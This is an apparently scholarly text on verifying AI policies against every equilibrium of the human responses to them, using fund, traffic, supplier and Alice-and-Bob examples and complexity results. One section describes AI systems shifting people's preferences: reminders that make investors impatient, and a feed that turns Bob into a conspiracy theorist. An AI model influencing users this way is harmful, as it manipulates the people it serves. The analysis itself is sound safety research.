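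A proof that relies on one selected equilibrium lacks this protection. At the crossing, let $x$ be the payoff of a slow driver who meets a fast one, which was 0 under the first signal policy. Suppose the developer predicts that drivers will choose whatever does better on average against someone equally likely to be slow or fast. Driving slowly then averages $(4 + x)/2$ and driving fast averages 2.5, so the developer predicts slow driving if $x$ is above 1. If the model has $x = 1.02$ but the true value is 0.98, this error of 0.04 is enough for the developer to predict that both will drive slowly and approve the policy, even though the same rule with the true payoff predicts that both will drive dangerously fast. A verifier that checks every equilibrium rejects the policy at both values, because "both fast" is an equilibrium whenever $x$ is at most 2.

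### How much error the fund can take

Under the two-payment cap, waiting beats asking by at least 0.081, and the advantage is smallest when all nine others ask. An error of $\delta$ in each payoff can make asking better by $\delta$ and waiting worse by $\delta$, which shrinks the advantage by $2\delta$. Waiting therefore remains the better choice, and "nobody asks" remains the only equilibrium, for any error below about 0.04 per payoff.

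Checking all $2\delta$-equilibria would give a less favourable answer here, because people lose little if they only occasionally make a choice that lowers their payoff. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.035, every investor asking with probability 0.2 is a $2\delta$-equilibrium. Each could gain only 0.067 by always waiting, yet three or more of them ask about 32 percent of the time.

A small change to the argument removes this problem. In an equilibrium of the true game, every strategy that a player uses with positive probability is a best response. In the modelled game, each of these strategies must therefore have a payoff within $2\delta$ of the best response's, not just their average. Game theorists call a combination of strategies with this property *well-supported*. The verifier only has to check well-supported $2\delta$-equilibria, and none of them includes a request, because every request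 lowers the requester's payoff by at least 0.081.

The same calculation works for other caps. The table gives the largest error for which waiting is always better, and the lowest $d$ for which waiting is always better if the payoffs are otherwise correct.

| Cap on payments | Smallest advantage of waiting | Error per payoff must be below | $d$ must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.686 |
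| 2 | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.051 | 0.747 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.889 |

A cap of one tolerates the least error in the payoffs because the AI would refuse nearly everyone in a run, so asking and waiting would have almost the same result. A cap of three tolerates the most, but it no longer limits early sales to 2.5 units if investors behave unexpectedly.

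An error of 0.04 is less than three percent of what an investor receives at maturity, and a motive the model leaves out could easily be larger. Suppose asking for money brings peace of mind worth 0.1, whether or not the AI pays. If everybody asks, each investor gets 1.425 on average, while one who waited instead would get 1.406, so the run is an equilibrium again. This is a realistic worry, since some depositors in the priority-account experiment withdrew even though another option always paid more.

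Errors with a known structure can be much larger without doing harm. In the model, investors care only about average amounts, but many people dislike risk. Under the cap of two, that dislike makes no difference, because asking never pays more than waiting and may pay less. Anyone who prefers more money to less will wait, whatever their attitude to risk.

Moderate impatience has a similar effect. At $d = 0.72$, an investor values the 1.5 at maturity at 1.08. The error of 0.42 is about ten times the general margin, but waiting is still better because every payment at maturity shrinks in the same proportion. If all investors have a $d$ between 0.667 and 0.711, both "nobody asks" and "everybody asks" are equilibria, and if they all have a $d$ below 0.667, everybody asks.

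The policy can fail even if only some investors are impatient. Suppose four of the ten have $d = 0.5$ and the other six value later money fully. Money at maturity is worth at most 0.75 to each of the four, so they do better by asking, whatever the others do. The other six still do best by waiting. In the only equilibrium, the four impatient investors ask, and the AI pays two and refuses two. Raising the cap to four would avoid the refusals, but the AI would then have to sell five units, twice the permitted amount. With the cap of two, the limit on early sales still holds because it doesn't depend on payoffs.

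A general margin therefore suits small measurement errors and rounding. For larger differences such as impatience, the modeller should include an unknown like $d$ and ask for a proof over its whole plausible range. Neither method helps with a motive nobody has thought of, because the size of the resulting error is unknown.

### Doubts about what others believe

The argument about $2\delta$ assumes that people play an equilibrium of one true game. If they are unsure about one another's payoffs, they may be playing a more complicated game in which those doubts matter. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that such doubts can change the result even when they seem negligible.

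Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) give a version with simple numbers in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. Two allies decide separately whether to attack. A joint attack is worth 0.4 to each, attacking alone is worth −0.6, and staying out is worth 0. If both know these payoffs for certain, and know that the other knows them, and so on without end, then both attacking is an equilibrium, and so is both staying out.

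Now suppose the attack is equally likely to be worthwhile or hopeless, and a hopeless attack has a payoff of −0.4 even if both allies take part. Only the first ally learns which case holds. If the attack is worthwhile, her computer automatically emails the second ally's computer, which confirms receipt. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

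If the second ally receives nothing, the chance that the attack is hopeless is two thirds, so he stays out. If the first ally sends a message and gets no reply, the chance that her message never arrived is also two thirds. He therefore stays out with at least that probability, so attacking is worth at most 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 to her, and she stays out too. The same reasoning applies after two messages or a hundred. Even if both allies know that the attack is worthwhile, and know that the other knows, through a hundred levels, neither attacks.

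In another version, the attack is either worthwhile, as before, or so promising that an ally would benefit from attacking even alone. The same chain of reasoning then leads both allies to attack in every case. A developer who has checked their beliefs to a hundred levels still can't tell which version the allies are in.

Weinstein and Yildiz generalise this using *rationalizable* strategies, which are those left after repeatedly removing any strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the others' remaining strategies. Every equilibrium strategy is rationalizable, but many rationalizable combinations are not equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that in a finite game, any rationalizable combination becomes the only rationalizable result under some beliefs extremely close to the modelled ones. "Close" means that people's beliefs about payoffs, their beliefs about those beliefs,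 and so on, nearly match the model for as many levels as anyone can check. The result requires that, for each strategy, some possible payoffs make it the best choice whatever the others do.

This affects the all-equilibria guarantee as well as predictions of a single equilibrium. In the earlier example of 100 drivers and two roads, a specification that allows at most 70 cars on a road, except with some small probability, holds at every equilibrium. But a driver who expects most others to choose the second road can rationally choose the first, and if all 100 expect this, they all end up on the first road. By the theorem, slightly different beliefs can make this the only rational result. Only a specification that holds at every rationalizable combination is safe from this kind of error.

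The theorem's condition on payoffs limits how worrying it is. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, observes that the condition amounts to dropping every assumption about payoffs that people hold in common, which is often an unnecessarily demanding test. In the email game, the reasoning starts from a case in which staying out is best whatever the other ally does. If everybody knows that no such case is possible, the reasoning can't start. The email game also gave the hopeless attack a prior probability of one half, and Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that approaches requiring similar prior probabilities reach a different conclusion.

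A shared bound on the payoffs can therefore limit the problem. Suppose the payoffs are within $\delta$ of the modelled ones in every situation anyone considers possible. If people's beliefs also come from the same prior probabilities, their private information acts like the signals in a correlated equilibrium. Their responses then form a correlated version of a $2\delta$-equilibrium, and the verifier can check all equilibria of that kind instead.

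The capped fund requires even weaker assumptions. If an investor's own payoffs are within the margin, waiting is best whatever the other investors do, so it doesn't matter what the investor thinks the others believe.

### When the AI changes what people want

The AI itself may also cause a margin measured before release to become too small. Suppose the fund's AI sends every investor a daily reminder of how much cash they could have today. On release day, investors value later money at 0.9 of its face value, and the capped policy passes. After a year of reminders, they value it at 0.7, and a run is an equilibrium. The measurements and the proof were both correct at release.

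Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a way to model this. The state of the world includes a variable $\theta$ for a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. After each action $a_t$ by the AI in state $s_t$, the next state and the person's next $\theta$ follow a probability distribution

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

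In the fund, $\theta$ could be $d$. If the modeller knows how reminders affect $d$, the verifier can include the change in the response game. If the modeller knows only a range, the proof has to cover every value the policy might produce. The capped policy passes if no message the AI may send can push anyone's $d$ to 0.711 or below. Few developers could establish such a limit from a short trial, though a ban on the reminders would make it easier.

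Including $\theta$ in the model helps predict what people will do, but it doesn't settle which of their preferences the AI should respect. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates seeing one at −100. But the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximises the total of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, will therefore keep showing him conspiracy theories if the interaction lasts more than two steps.

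Judging everything by Bob's original preferences avoids this, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, the AI will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI should often do nothing.

A specification that requires people to be satisfied can therefore hold at every equilibrium because the AI has changed what satisfies them. Adding a margin on the payoffs would not detect this, since the payoffs may be exactly right. The fund avoids the problem because its rules count units sold and requests refused, and changing what investors want doesn't change those counts. A specification for a system such as a companion chatbot or a news feed is harder to write without mentioning what users want, so the designers have to decide how the AI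 may change those wants.

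## When the guarantee says too little

Even when the game has the right players and payoffs, a verifier can prove something of little use. In some games, the equilibria are so bad or so varied that any property they all share also holds for almost any behaviour. Other games have no equilibrium, so any claim about "every equilibrium" is true, however unsafe the policy is.

### Wider sets of equilibria

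A modeller who doubts that people reach a Nash equilibrium can choose a wider solution concept. Imagine that somebody draws a combination of strategies from a known probability distribution $D$ and privately tells each person their part. $D$ is a *correlated equilibrium* if nobody who has heard their part can gain by doing something else. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if nobody can gain by committing to one fixed strategy before hearing anything:

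$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim D}\,[u_i(\sigma)] \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim D}\,[u_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i})] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every fixed } s_i.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which people's choices are independent, and every correlated equilibrium is also coarse correlated. These equilibria can arise without anyone handing out advice. Tim Roughgarden (2015) explains in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that coarse correlated equilibria describe the long-run record of play by *no-regret* learners, people who on average would not have done better by sticking to any single strategy throughout.

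Allowing a wider set of human responses lets the modeller assume less about people, but it also means the verifier can prove less. Suppose drivers at the crossing with the first signal policy have a third option, jumping the light. A jumper gets 2 if the other driver is slow and 1 otherwise, and anyone who meets a jumper gets the same as if they had met a fast car. A driver therefore always gets 1 less by jumping than by driving fast. No correlated equilibrium includes jumping, because a driver who was supposed to jump would do better by driving fast.

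But suppose both drivers drive slowly on 60 percent of mornings and both jump on the other 40 percent. Each averages 2.8. If one driver left this pattern while the other kept to it, that driver would average 2.4 by always driving slowly, 2.6 by always driving fast and 1.6 by always jumping, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A specification that forbids jumping therefore holds at every correlated equilibrium but not at every coarse correlated one.

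For some policies, widening the set of equilibria doesn't weaken the guarantee. Under the capped policy, investors in the fund can only wait or ask, and waiting is always better. An investor who sometimes asked would do better by always waiting, so no coarse correlated equilibrium includes a request.

### The price of anarchy

Many guarantees concern a quantity, such as delay, rather than a rule. The usual measure is the *price of anarchy*, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any combination of strategies could achieve. A ratio of 1 means that every equilibrium achieves that lowest cost. Because the ratio is defined by the worst equilibrium, an upper limit on it holds for every equilibrium.

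The best-known example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. A large number of drivers travel from one town to another. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes $x^p$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it, where the power $p$ determines how suddenly it jams. The short road never takes more than an hour, so at equilibrium everybody uses it and everybody needs an hour. A planner who sent a fraction $x$ down the short road would achieve an average of

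$$x \cdot x^p + (1 - x)$$

hours. When $p = 1$, the best choice is $x = 1/2$, which gives an average of 3/4 of an hour and a price of anarchy of 4/3. For other powers, the best choice is $x = (p+1)^{-1/p}$.

| Power $p$ | Best share on the short road | Best average time (hours) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3.51 |
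| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 18.3 |

As the power grows, the best average approaches zero while the equilibrium average stays at an hour, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

The equilibrium is also the worst outcome these drivers could produce. Neither road ever takes more than an hour, so the average trip takes at most an hour however the drivers divide between them. If a verifier proved that "the average trip takes at most an hour at every equilibrium", the assumption that drivers are rational would add nothing to the guarantee, because the same bound holds for any behaviour.

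### Bounds that hold for the wider sets

*Distributed control and game design* (2019) observes that the efficiency a designer can guarantee gets worse as the class of equilibria grows, but Roughgarden found a large family of bounds that don't get worse.

Let $C_i(s)$ be player $i$'s cost under the combination $s$, and let $C(s)$ be the sum of all players' costs. Roughgarden calls a game *$(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth* if, for every two combinations $s$ and $s^*$,

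$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ \leq\ \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

The left side adds up the cost each player would have if they alone switched from $s$ to their part of $s^*$. The condition limits how much the other players' choices can worsen the result of a switch.

Now let $s$ be a Nash equilibrium and $s^*$ the cheapest combination. No player can lower their cost by switching alone, so

$$C(s) = \sum_i C_i(s) \ \leq\ \sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ \leq\ \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

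If $\lambda$ is positive and $\mu$ is less than 1, moving the last term to the left and dividing gives

$$C(s) \ \leq\ \frac{\lambda}{1 - \mu}\, C(s^*).$$

The price of anarchy is therefore at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$.

In a road network where the delay on each road equals the number of cars on it, suppose $y$ drivers use a road in the best outcome and $z$ use it at equilibrium. A driver who switches to it alone meets at most $z + 1$ cars, counting their own, so the delays for the $y$ drivers, each switching alone, add up to at most $y(z+1)$. For whole numbers, this is never more than $\frac{5}{3}y^2 + \frac{1}{3}z^2$, where $y^2$ and $z^2$ are the total delays on that road in the two outcomes. Summing over all roads gives $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, so the total delay at any equilibrium is at most 5/2 times that of the best outcome. The same bound holds when each road also has a fixed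 delay and when delay is any constant multiple of the number of cars.

Three drivers are enough to reach this limit. Each has their own main street and side street. They can drive along those two, or take a detour over both of the other drivers' main streets and one of the other drivers' side streets. No two detours share a side street. If everyone stays on their own streets, each trip takes 2. If everyone takes the detour, each main street carries two cars and each side street carries one, so each trip takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A driver who went back alone would be the third car on their main street and the second on their side street, so their trip would still take 5. The detours are therefore an equilibrium.

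The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to show that no player gains by switching to their part of $s^*$. That part is a fixed strategy, and a coarse correlated equilibrium rules out gains from fixed strategies too. The smoothness condition holds for every combination, including those that no rational person would choose. The same steps therefore work for averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \ \leq\ \sum_i \mathbb{E}[C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})] \ \leq\ \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, \mathbb{E}[C(s)].$$

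Roughgarden calls this an *extension theorem*. Any bound proved this way for Nash equilibria holds unchanged for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. The bound also covers people whose behaviour keeps cycling forever, as long as they use no-regret learning.

It also helps with the early rounds, before people have finished learning. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that the bound gets worse only in proportion to how far people are from a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the road network, if each of $k$ drivers could have saved at most $\varepsilon$ per trip by sticking to one route, the average total is at most $2.5\,C(s^*) + 1.5\,k\varepsilon$. A developer could estimate $\varepsilon$ from data collected after release, without knowing whether drivers have settled.

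*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out that the smoothness bound can be higher than the true price of anarchy, so the verifier may reject an acceptable policy. The bound may also fail when people are unsure of one another's preferences. In *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (2014), Roughgarden extends it to cases where preferences are statistically independent, but notes that no general extension exists when they are correlated, as with investors who all read the same bad news.

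### A low total cost is not yet safety

Under the open policy, the fund pays its ten investors 15 in total if everybody waits and 8 if everybody asks. The second case, a run, is the worst equilibrium, so investors always receive at least 53 percent of the best possible total. A run meets this guarantee but breaks both of the fund's rules. No behaviour can bring the total below 8, so this is another bound that holds whether or not the investors are at an equilibrium.

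The example of the 100 drivers who choose between two equal roads, with at most 70 cars allowed on either, shows the same problem. If each driver's delay equals the number of cars on their road, the lowest possible total delay is 5,000, and putting all 100 cars on one road gives a total of 10,000. This is twice the lowest total, which is within the general limit of 5/2, so the limit does not rule out this outcome, even though it breaks the 70-car rule.

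A sum of costs also leaves out anyone who isn't a player. Roughgarden's proof works for other measures of total cost as long as the measure never exceeds the sum of the players' costs. Harm to a pedestrian can break that condition because it adds nothing to the drivers' costs. The developers could add such harm to the drivers' costs, but the result would be a different game.

A bound on the average cost also allows rare disasters. If the average total cost is at most 2.5 times the best, Markov's inequality implies that the cost reaches 25 times the best no more than 10 percent of the time. Lowering that risk to 1 percent by the same argument would require a specification that allows costs up to 250 times the best, which few safety specifications could do.

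A cost bound can prove safety when the specification limits the same total cost. If trips average 10 minutes in the best outcome and the specification allows an average of 30, a bound of 5/2 guarantees an average of at most 25 minutes at every equilibrium, so the policy is safe. For any other specification, the verifier has to check the specification itself at every equilibrium.

### People who meet again and again

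Repetition can enlarge the equilibrium set even if the solution concept stays the same. Suppose an AI buys a hospital's supplies each week from whichever of two suppliers quotes the lower price, and splits the order if they quote the same. Each supplier can quote high or low. Their weekly profits, with supplier A's first, are:

| | B quotes low | B quotes high |
|---|---|---|
| **A quotes low** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
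| **A quotes high** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each supplier always does better by quoting low, although both would earn more if both quoted high. The specification requires that the hospital never pay the high price. If the suppliers meet only once, the only equilibrium is for both to quote low, so the AI's policy passes.

Now suppose the suppliers compete every week with no fixed end, and a unit of profit next week is worth $\delta$ times as much to them as one this week. Each quotes the high price until somebody undercuts, then quotes the low price forever. A supplier who keeps quoting high earns 3 a week. One who undercuts earns 4 that week and 2 every week afterwards, which is worth the same as earning $4 - 2\delta$ every week. If $\delta$ is at least 1/2, that is no more than 3, so there is an equilibrium in which the hospital pays the high price every week.

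Much stranger patterns are also equilibria. For example, both suppliers might quote high for three weeks out of four, with A taking the whole order at the low price in the fourth. B then averages only 2.25 a week while A averages 3.25. But B could expect just 2 a week after breaking the arrangement, so B keeps to it if $\delta$ is at least about 0.9.

The general result is the *folk theorem*. If players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game allows can arise in a Nash equilibrium, provided every player gets more than their guaranteed minimum. That minimum is the most a player can secure when all the others try to minimize that player's payoff. For each supplier it is 2, which they can secure by always quoting low. Players can enforce almost any arrangement by threatening to hold a defector to the minimum.

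So when players are patient, an all-equilibria guarantee excludes little beyond outcomes that leave someone below their minimum. If those minimums are low, the guarantee is barely stronger than an all-behaviours guarantee.

Requiring credible threats often doesn't help. The suppliers' threat is already credible, since both quoting low is an equilibrium of each week's game. *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2022) gives an example in which players care only about their long-run average. Each of two players can secure an average of 1 by staying put, and both get 2 if they keep moving back and forth. Every outcome in which both average at least 1 is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome. If one player departs from the plan, the other punishes them for a long but limited time, and then both return to the plan. Because the punishment ends, it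 doesn't lower the punisher's long-run average.

Even the capped fund is affected if it reopens every year with the same ten investors, who learn afterwards how many of them asked. They might plan to ask every year until all ten have asked in the same year, and to wait from then on. An investor who holds back in the first year gets 1.406 instead of an average of 1.325, a gain of 0.081. But everybody then asks again the next year, so that investor averages 1.325 instead of the 1.5 they would have received if everybody had waited, a loss of 0.175. If next year's money counts at least half as much as this year's, holding back doesn't pay. The plan is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and under it the AI refuses eight people in the first year.

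We should not expect real investors to do this, because they would all be better off waiting. But a verifier that requires safety at every equilibrium of the repeated game must still reject the capped policy on rule two. Rule one holds under all behaviours.

The developers have some ways to avoid this problem. If the fund closes after a known number of years, investors can reason backwards from the last year, and waiting every year is the only subgame-perfect outcome. The AI could also keep the number of requests secret. Once two investors have asked, everyone still in the fund receives 1.406 no matter how many others ask, so the investors could hardly tell that one of them had waited instead of asking.

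A modeller could instead assume that people ignore the past, which makes every round a separate game. That may be reasonable for thousands of strangers on a road, but it would be reckless for two suppliers who watch each other's prices every week.

### Passing because nobody can respond rationally

If the verifier doesn't check that an equilibrium exists, an obviously bad policy can pass. Suppose a guard watches one of two shops while a thief picks one to rob. If they choose the same shop, the thief wants to switch, and if they choose different shops, the guard does. Without randomising, they have no equilibrium, so "the thief fails at every equilibrium" is true only because there are no equilibria to check. If they can randomise, there is an equilibrium in which each picks either shop with equal probability, and the thief succeeds half the time.

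Roughgarden deals with the same difficulty by leaving the price of anarchy undefined when a game has no equilibrium. He notes that smoothness bounds are still useful in games that lack a non-randomised equilibrium, because they also apply to wider sets of equilibria that are never empty.

Allowing randomisation solves the problem in the shops because they have finitely many players and strategies. Games that go on for ever are less straightforward. In a *mean-payoff game*, players move around a graph indefinitely, each move brings rewards, and a player's payoff is the long-run average reward. Brice and colleagues analyse such games without randomisation, where Nash equilibria always exist but subgame-perfect equilibria may not.

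Suppose Alice and Bob take turns. On her turn, Alice can stop the game, which gives both players a long-run average reward of 1. On his turn, Bob can stop it, which gives both 2. If nobody ever stops, Alice gets less than 1 and Bob more than 2, say 0 and 3. Stopping earlier or later doesn't change these averages, because rewards from before the stop don't affect them.

If Alice planned to stop on some future turn, Bob would stop just before it, because he gets 2 if he stops and only 1 if she does. But if Bob is about to stop, Alice does better to wait, because she then gets 2 instead of 1. So at a subgame-perfect equilibrium, Alice never stops. Bob then never stops either, because he gets 3 if the game goes on forever. That leaves Alice with 0, so she would rather stop and get 1. This contradicts her never stopping, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists.

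Brice and colleagues add an AI that has no moves and always gets 0, and ask whether it gets more than 1 against every rational response. It doesn't, but the ordinary definition of rational verification accepts it because no response counts as rational. They call this "the temptation of chaos". The temptation is greatest for a developer who uses a program to search for policies that pass, because the search might return a policy that makes rational behaviour impossible, along with a valid proof that it passes.

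### Checking the most nearly rational responses

Rejecting every policy without an equilibrium is one remedy, but it tells the developer nothing about what people would do under the policy. In his thesis, Brice argues for *achaotic* rational verification, which checks the responses that are as rational as possible. Let $E_\varepsilon(\pi)$ now contain the combinations in which, after any sequence of moves, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. The verifier finds the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which this set isn't empty, called $\varepsilon_{\min}$, and requires

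$$o(\pi, \sigma) \in S \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in E_{\varepsilon_{\min}}(\pi).$$

If an exact equilibrium exists, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 0 and the achaotic check is the same as the ordinary one. Brice and colleagues prove that a smallest value always exists in mean-payoff games. The achaotic check is harder to compute than the ordinary check.

For Alice and Bob, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 1. In one of the most nearly rational combinations, each stops at every opportunity. Bob can't improve on this, and Alice could gain exactly 1 by letting Bob stop first. The AI gets 0 in all of the most nearly rational combinations, so it now fails any threshold of 0 or more.

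The thesis also closes a gap in the definition that Brice and colleagues published in 2023, which applies a single $\varepsilon$ to the whole set of strategies the AI may follow. If one strategy has an exact equilibrium and another has none, $\varepsilon$ can be 0, and the second strategy passes unchecked. Brice's later definition finds the smallest $\varepsilon$ for each strategy separately. This matters for any policy that leaves some of the AI's moves open.

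A developer should look at the size of $\varepsilon_{\min}$ as well as the verdict. An error of 1 is large in a game whose payoffs run from 0 to 3, and it allows behaviour that is hard to call rational. For instance, the combination in which nobody ever stops qualifies, although Alice could raise her payoff from 0 to 1 by stopping. As $\varepsilon_{\min}$ grows, the achaotic check approaches an all-behaviours check.

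Another option is to use a more permissive kind of equilibrium. A *weak* subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out only gains from departing from the plan a finite number of times. Every mean-payoff game has one, and *The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) gives a shorter proof of this. For Alice and Bob, the plan in which Alice never stops and Bob always does is a weak equilibrium. Bob still gets 2 if he puts off stopping for a hundred turns, and he would get 3 only if he put it off forever.

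The two repairs can give different verdicts. Suppose the specification says that somebody eventually stops. This holds at every weak equilibrium, because if nobody were going to stop, Alice could gain by stopping once. But the policy fails the achaotic check, because going on forever is among the most nearly rational responses. For a safety proof, the achaotic verdict seems the better one to act on, because putting something off indefinitely is fairly common behaviour and the weak concept excludes it.

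Among the types of game that Brice studies, this problem arises only for subgame-perfect equilibria with long-run average payoffs. Subgame-perfect equilibria always exist when payoffs are discounted sums of rewards, even if players value the present only slightly more than the future. Discounting is often the more realistic model, since most people prefer money today to money in thirty years. But the folk theorem can still weaken the guarantee under discounting, because the hospital still pays the high price when the two suppliers discount the future.

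## How hard it is to check every equilibrium

A verifier also has to finish in a reasonable time. Each of the ten investors in the fund either asks or waits, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and a computer can test them all in an instant. With fifty investors, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, which would take 36 years to test at a million per second.

Symmetry can reduce this number. The fund's investors are interchangeable, so only the number who ask matters. That leaves 11 cases for ten investors and 51 for fifty. If four of the ten are impatient, the verifier has to count the two groups separately, which gives 5 × 7 = 35 cases. If all ten differ, the verifier has to check all 1,024 cases.

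People can also randomise, and no list covers every possible probability. The verifier can instead go through the *supports*, the sets of strategies that each player uses with positive probability. An investor may always ask, always wait or mix the two, so ten different investors have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations of supports. For each combination, the verifier has to solve equations for the probabilities.

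### Two players with many strategies

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input. A problem is in the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here "short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast method for solving any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

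Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) show in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that many questions about equilibria are NP-hard even for two players. They turn a well-known logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle has $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false", and the task is to choose values that satisfy every clause.

Each player can name a setting ("$x_1$ is true"), a variable or a clause, or choose a separate option called $f$. If both choose $f$, each gets 0, and this is always an equilibrium. If the puzzle has a solution, there is another equilibrium in which each player names one of the solution's $n$ settings, picking each with probability $1/n$, and gets 1. The game has no other equilibria.

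The option to name a clause rules out wrong solutions. Naming a clause gives a payoff of 2 if the other player names a setting that doesn't satisfy it, and $2 - n$ if the setting does. If none of the other player's settings satisfies a particular clause, naming that clause always gives 2, which is more than 1, so the combination is not an equilibrium. The option to name a variable similarly ensures that neither player leaves a variable out. If the other player names settings of $x_1$ less than $1/n$ of the time, naming the variable $x_1$ gives an average payoff of more than 1.

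Suppose the specification accepts only the outcome in which both players choose $f$. The all-equilibria guarantee then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every game could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. For a puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses, each player has 701 strategies, and a laptop could easily store the payoffs.

Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, or whether a player uses a particular strategy in any equilibrium. A verifier must answer the second question if the specification forbids an action. These results hold even when the two players are interchangeable, because the difficulty comes from the number of strategies.

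### Three or more players

With two players, the equations for a given support are linear, and their solutions can be written as fractions. The equations are not linear with three players, because each player's average payoff involves products of the other two players' probabilities. In the fund's randomised equilibrium under the open policy, the probability 0.58 approximates a solution to an equation of degree nine.

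*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) surveys the problems that amount to asking whether some real numbers satisfy a list of polynomial equations and inequalities. These problems form the class ∃ℝ, which contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory if time doesn't matter. The hardest problems in a class are *complete* for it. In games with three or more players, the ∃ℝ-complete problems include whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a certain payoff, whether some equilibrium uses only strategies from a given list, and whether a second equilibrium exists.

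Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, prove that these questions are just as hard when the three players' payoffs always add up to zero. They also prove that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether a game has a *strong* equilibrium, in which no group can change strategies together so that all its members gain. Other researchers had shown that a computer can quickly check a proposed strong equilibrium if its probabilities are fractions, and had mistakenly concluded that the existence question was in NP. But in some games every strong equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, and even when a game has one with only fractions, those fractions may need exponentially many digits.

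A verifier that checks all ε-equilibria, to allow for errors in the payoffs, largely avoids this difficulty. It can round the probabilities in an unsafe equilibrium to a few digits, and the result is still an ε-equilibrium and almost as unsafe.

### Games that go on over time

Brice and colleagues study graph games in which how hard it is to check every equilibrium depends on the players' goals. They consider five kinds of goal and prove results for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria.

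| What each player wants | Every Nash equilibrium | Every subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Parity: certain situations should recur for ever and others should not | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Reachability: get to a target as fast as possible | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff: a high long-run average reward | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Energy: a running total, such as fuel or money, never falls below zero | undecidable | undecidable |
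| Discounted sum: a high total, with later rewards counting less | unknown whether decidable | unknown whether decidable |

The class *coNP* is defined like NP, but with short proofs for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. A problem is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. For energy goals and Nash equilibrium, a program can search for an unsafe equilibrium and will eventually find one if it exists. But if the policy is safe, the search may never end. A modeller can avoid this by capping the running total, for example at the capacity of a fuel tank, because the game then has only finitely many situations.

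The last row of the table is inconvenient because discounting is a realistic assumption about people. Brice and colleagues show that this case is at least as hard as a problem that has been open for years. One form of that problem is to decide whether a stream of rewards, each equal to one of two given numbers, can have a discounted sum exactly equal to a given target. In practice, the modeller can drop the later years, treat what they would have added as an error in the payoffs, and check the ε-equilibria of the finite game that remains. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1 a year and each year counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, everything after year 100 adds at most 0.12 to a total that can reach 20.

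Goals in linear temporal logic, the language that EVE uses, are much harder to check. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that the main equilibrium questions for such goals are complete for *2EXPTIME*, where the time can grow like $2^{2^n}$. This number is 256 for $n = 3$ and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for $n = 6$. Checking the same kind of specification against all behaviours needs only a moderate amount of memory. Assuming that people are rational lets more policies pass, but it can make the check far harder.

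Restricting the players' goals to a fragment of the logic called *GR(1)* makes the problem easier. Formulas in this fragment have the form "if these things keep happening, then those things keep happening", such as "if customers keep placing orders, the warehouse keeps sending parcels". With these goals, the problem is PSPACE-complete when the specification can be any temporal-logic formula. If the property the verifier searches for is also in GR(1), the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

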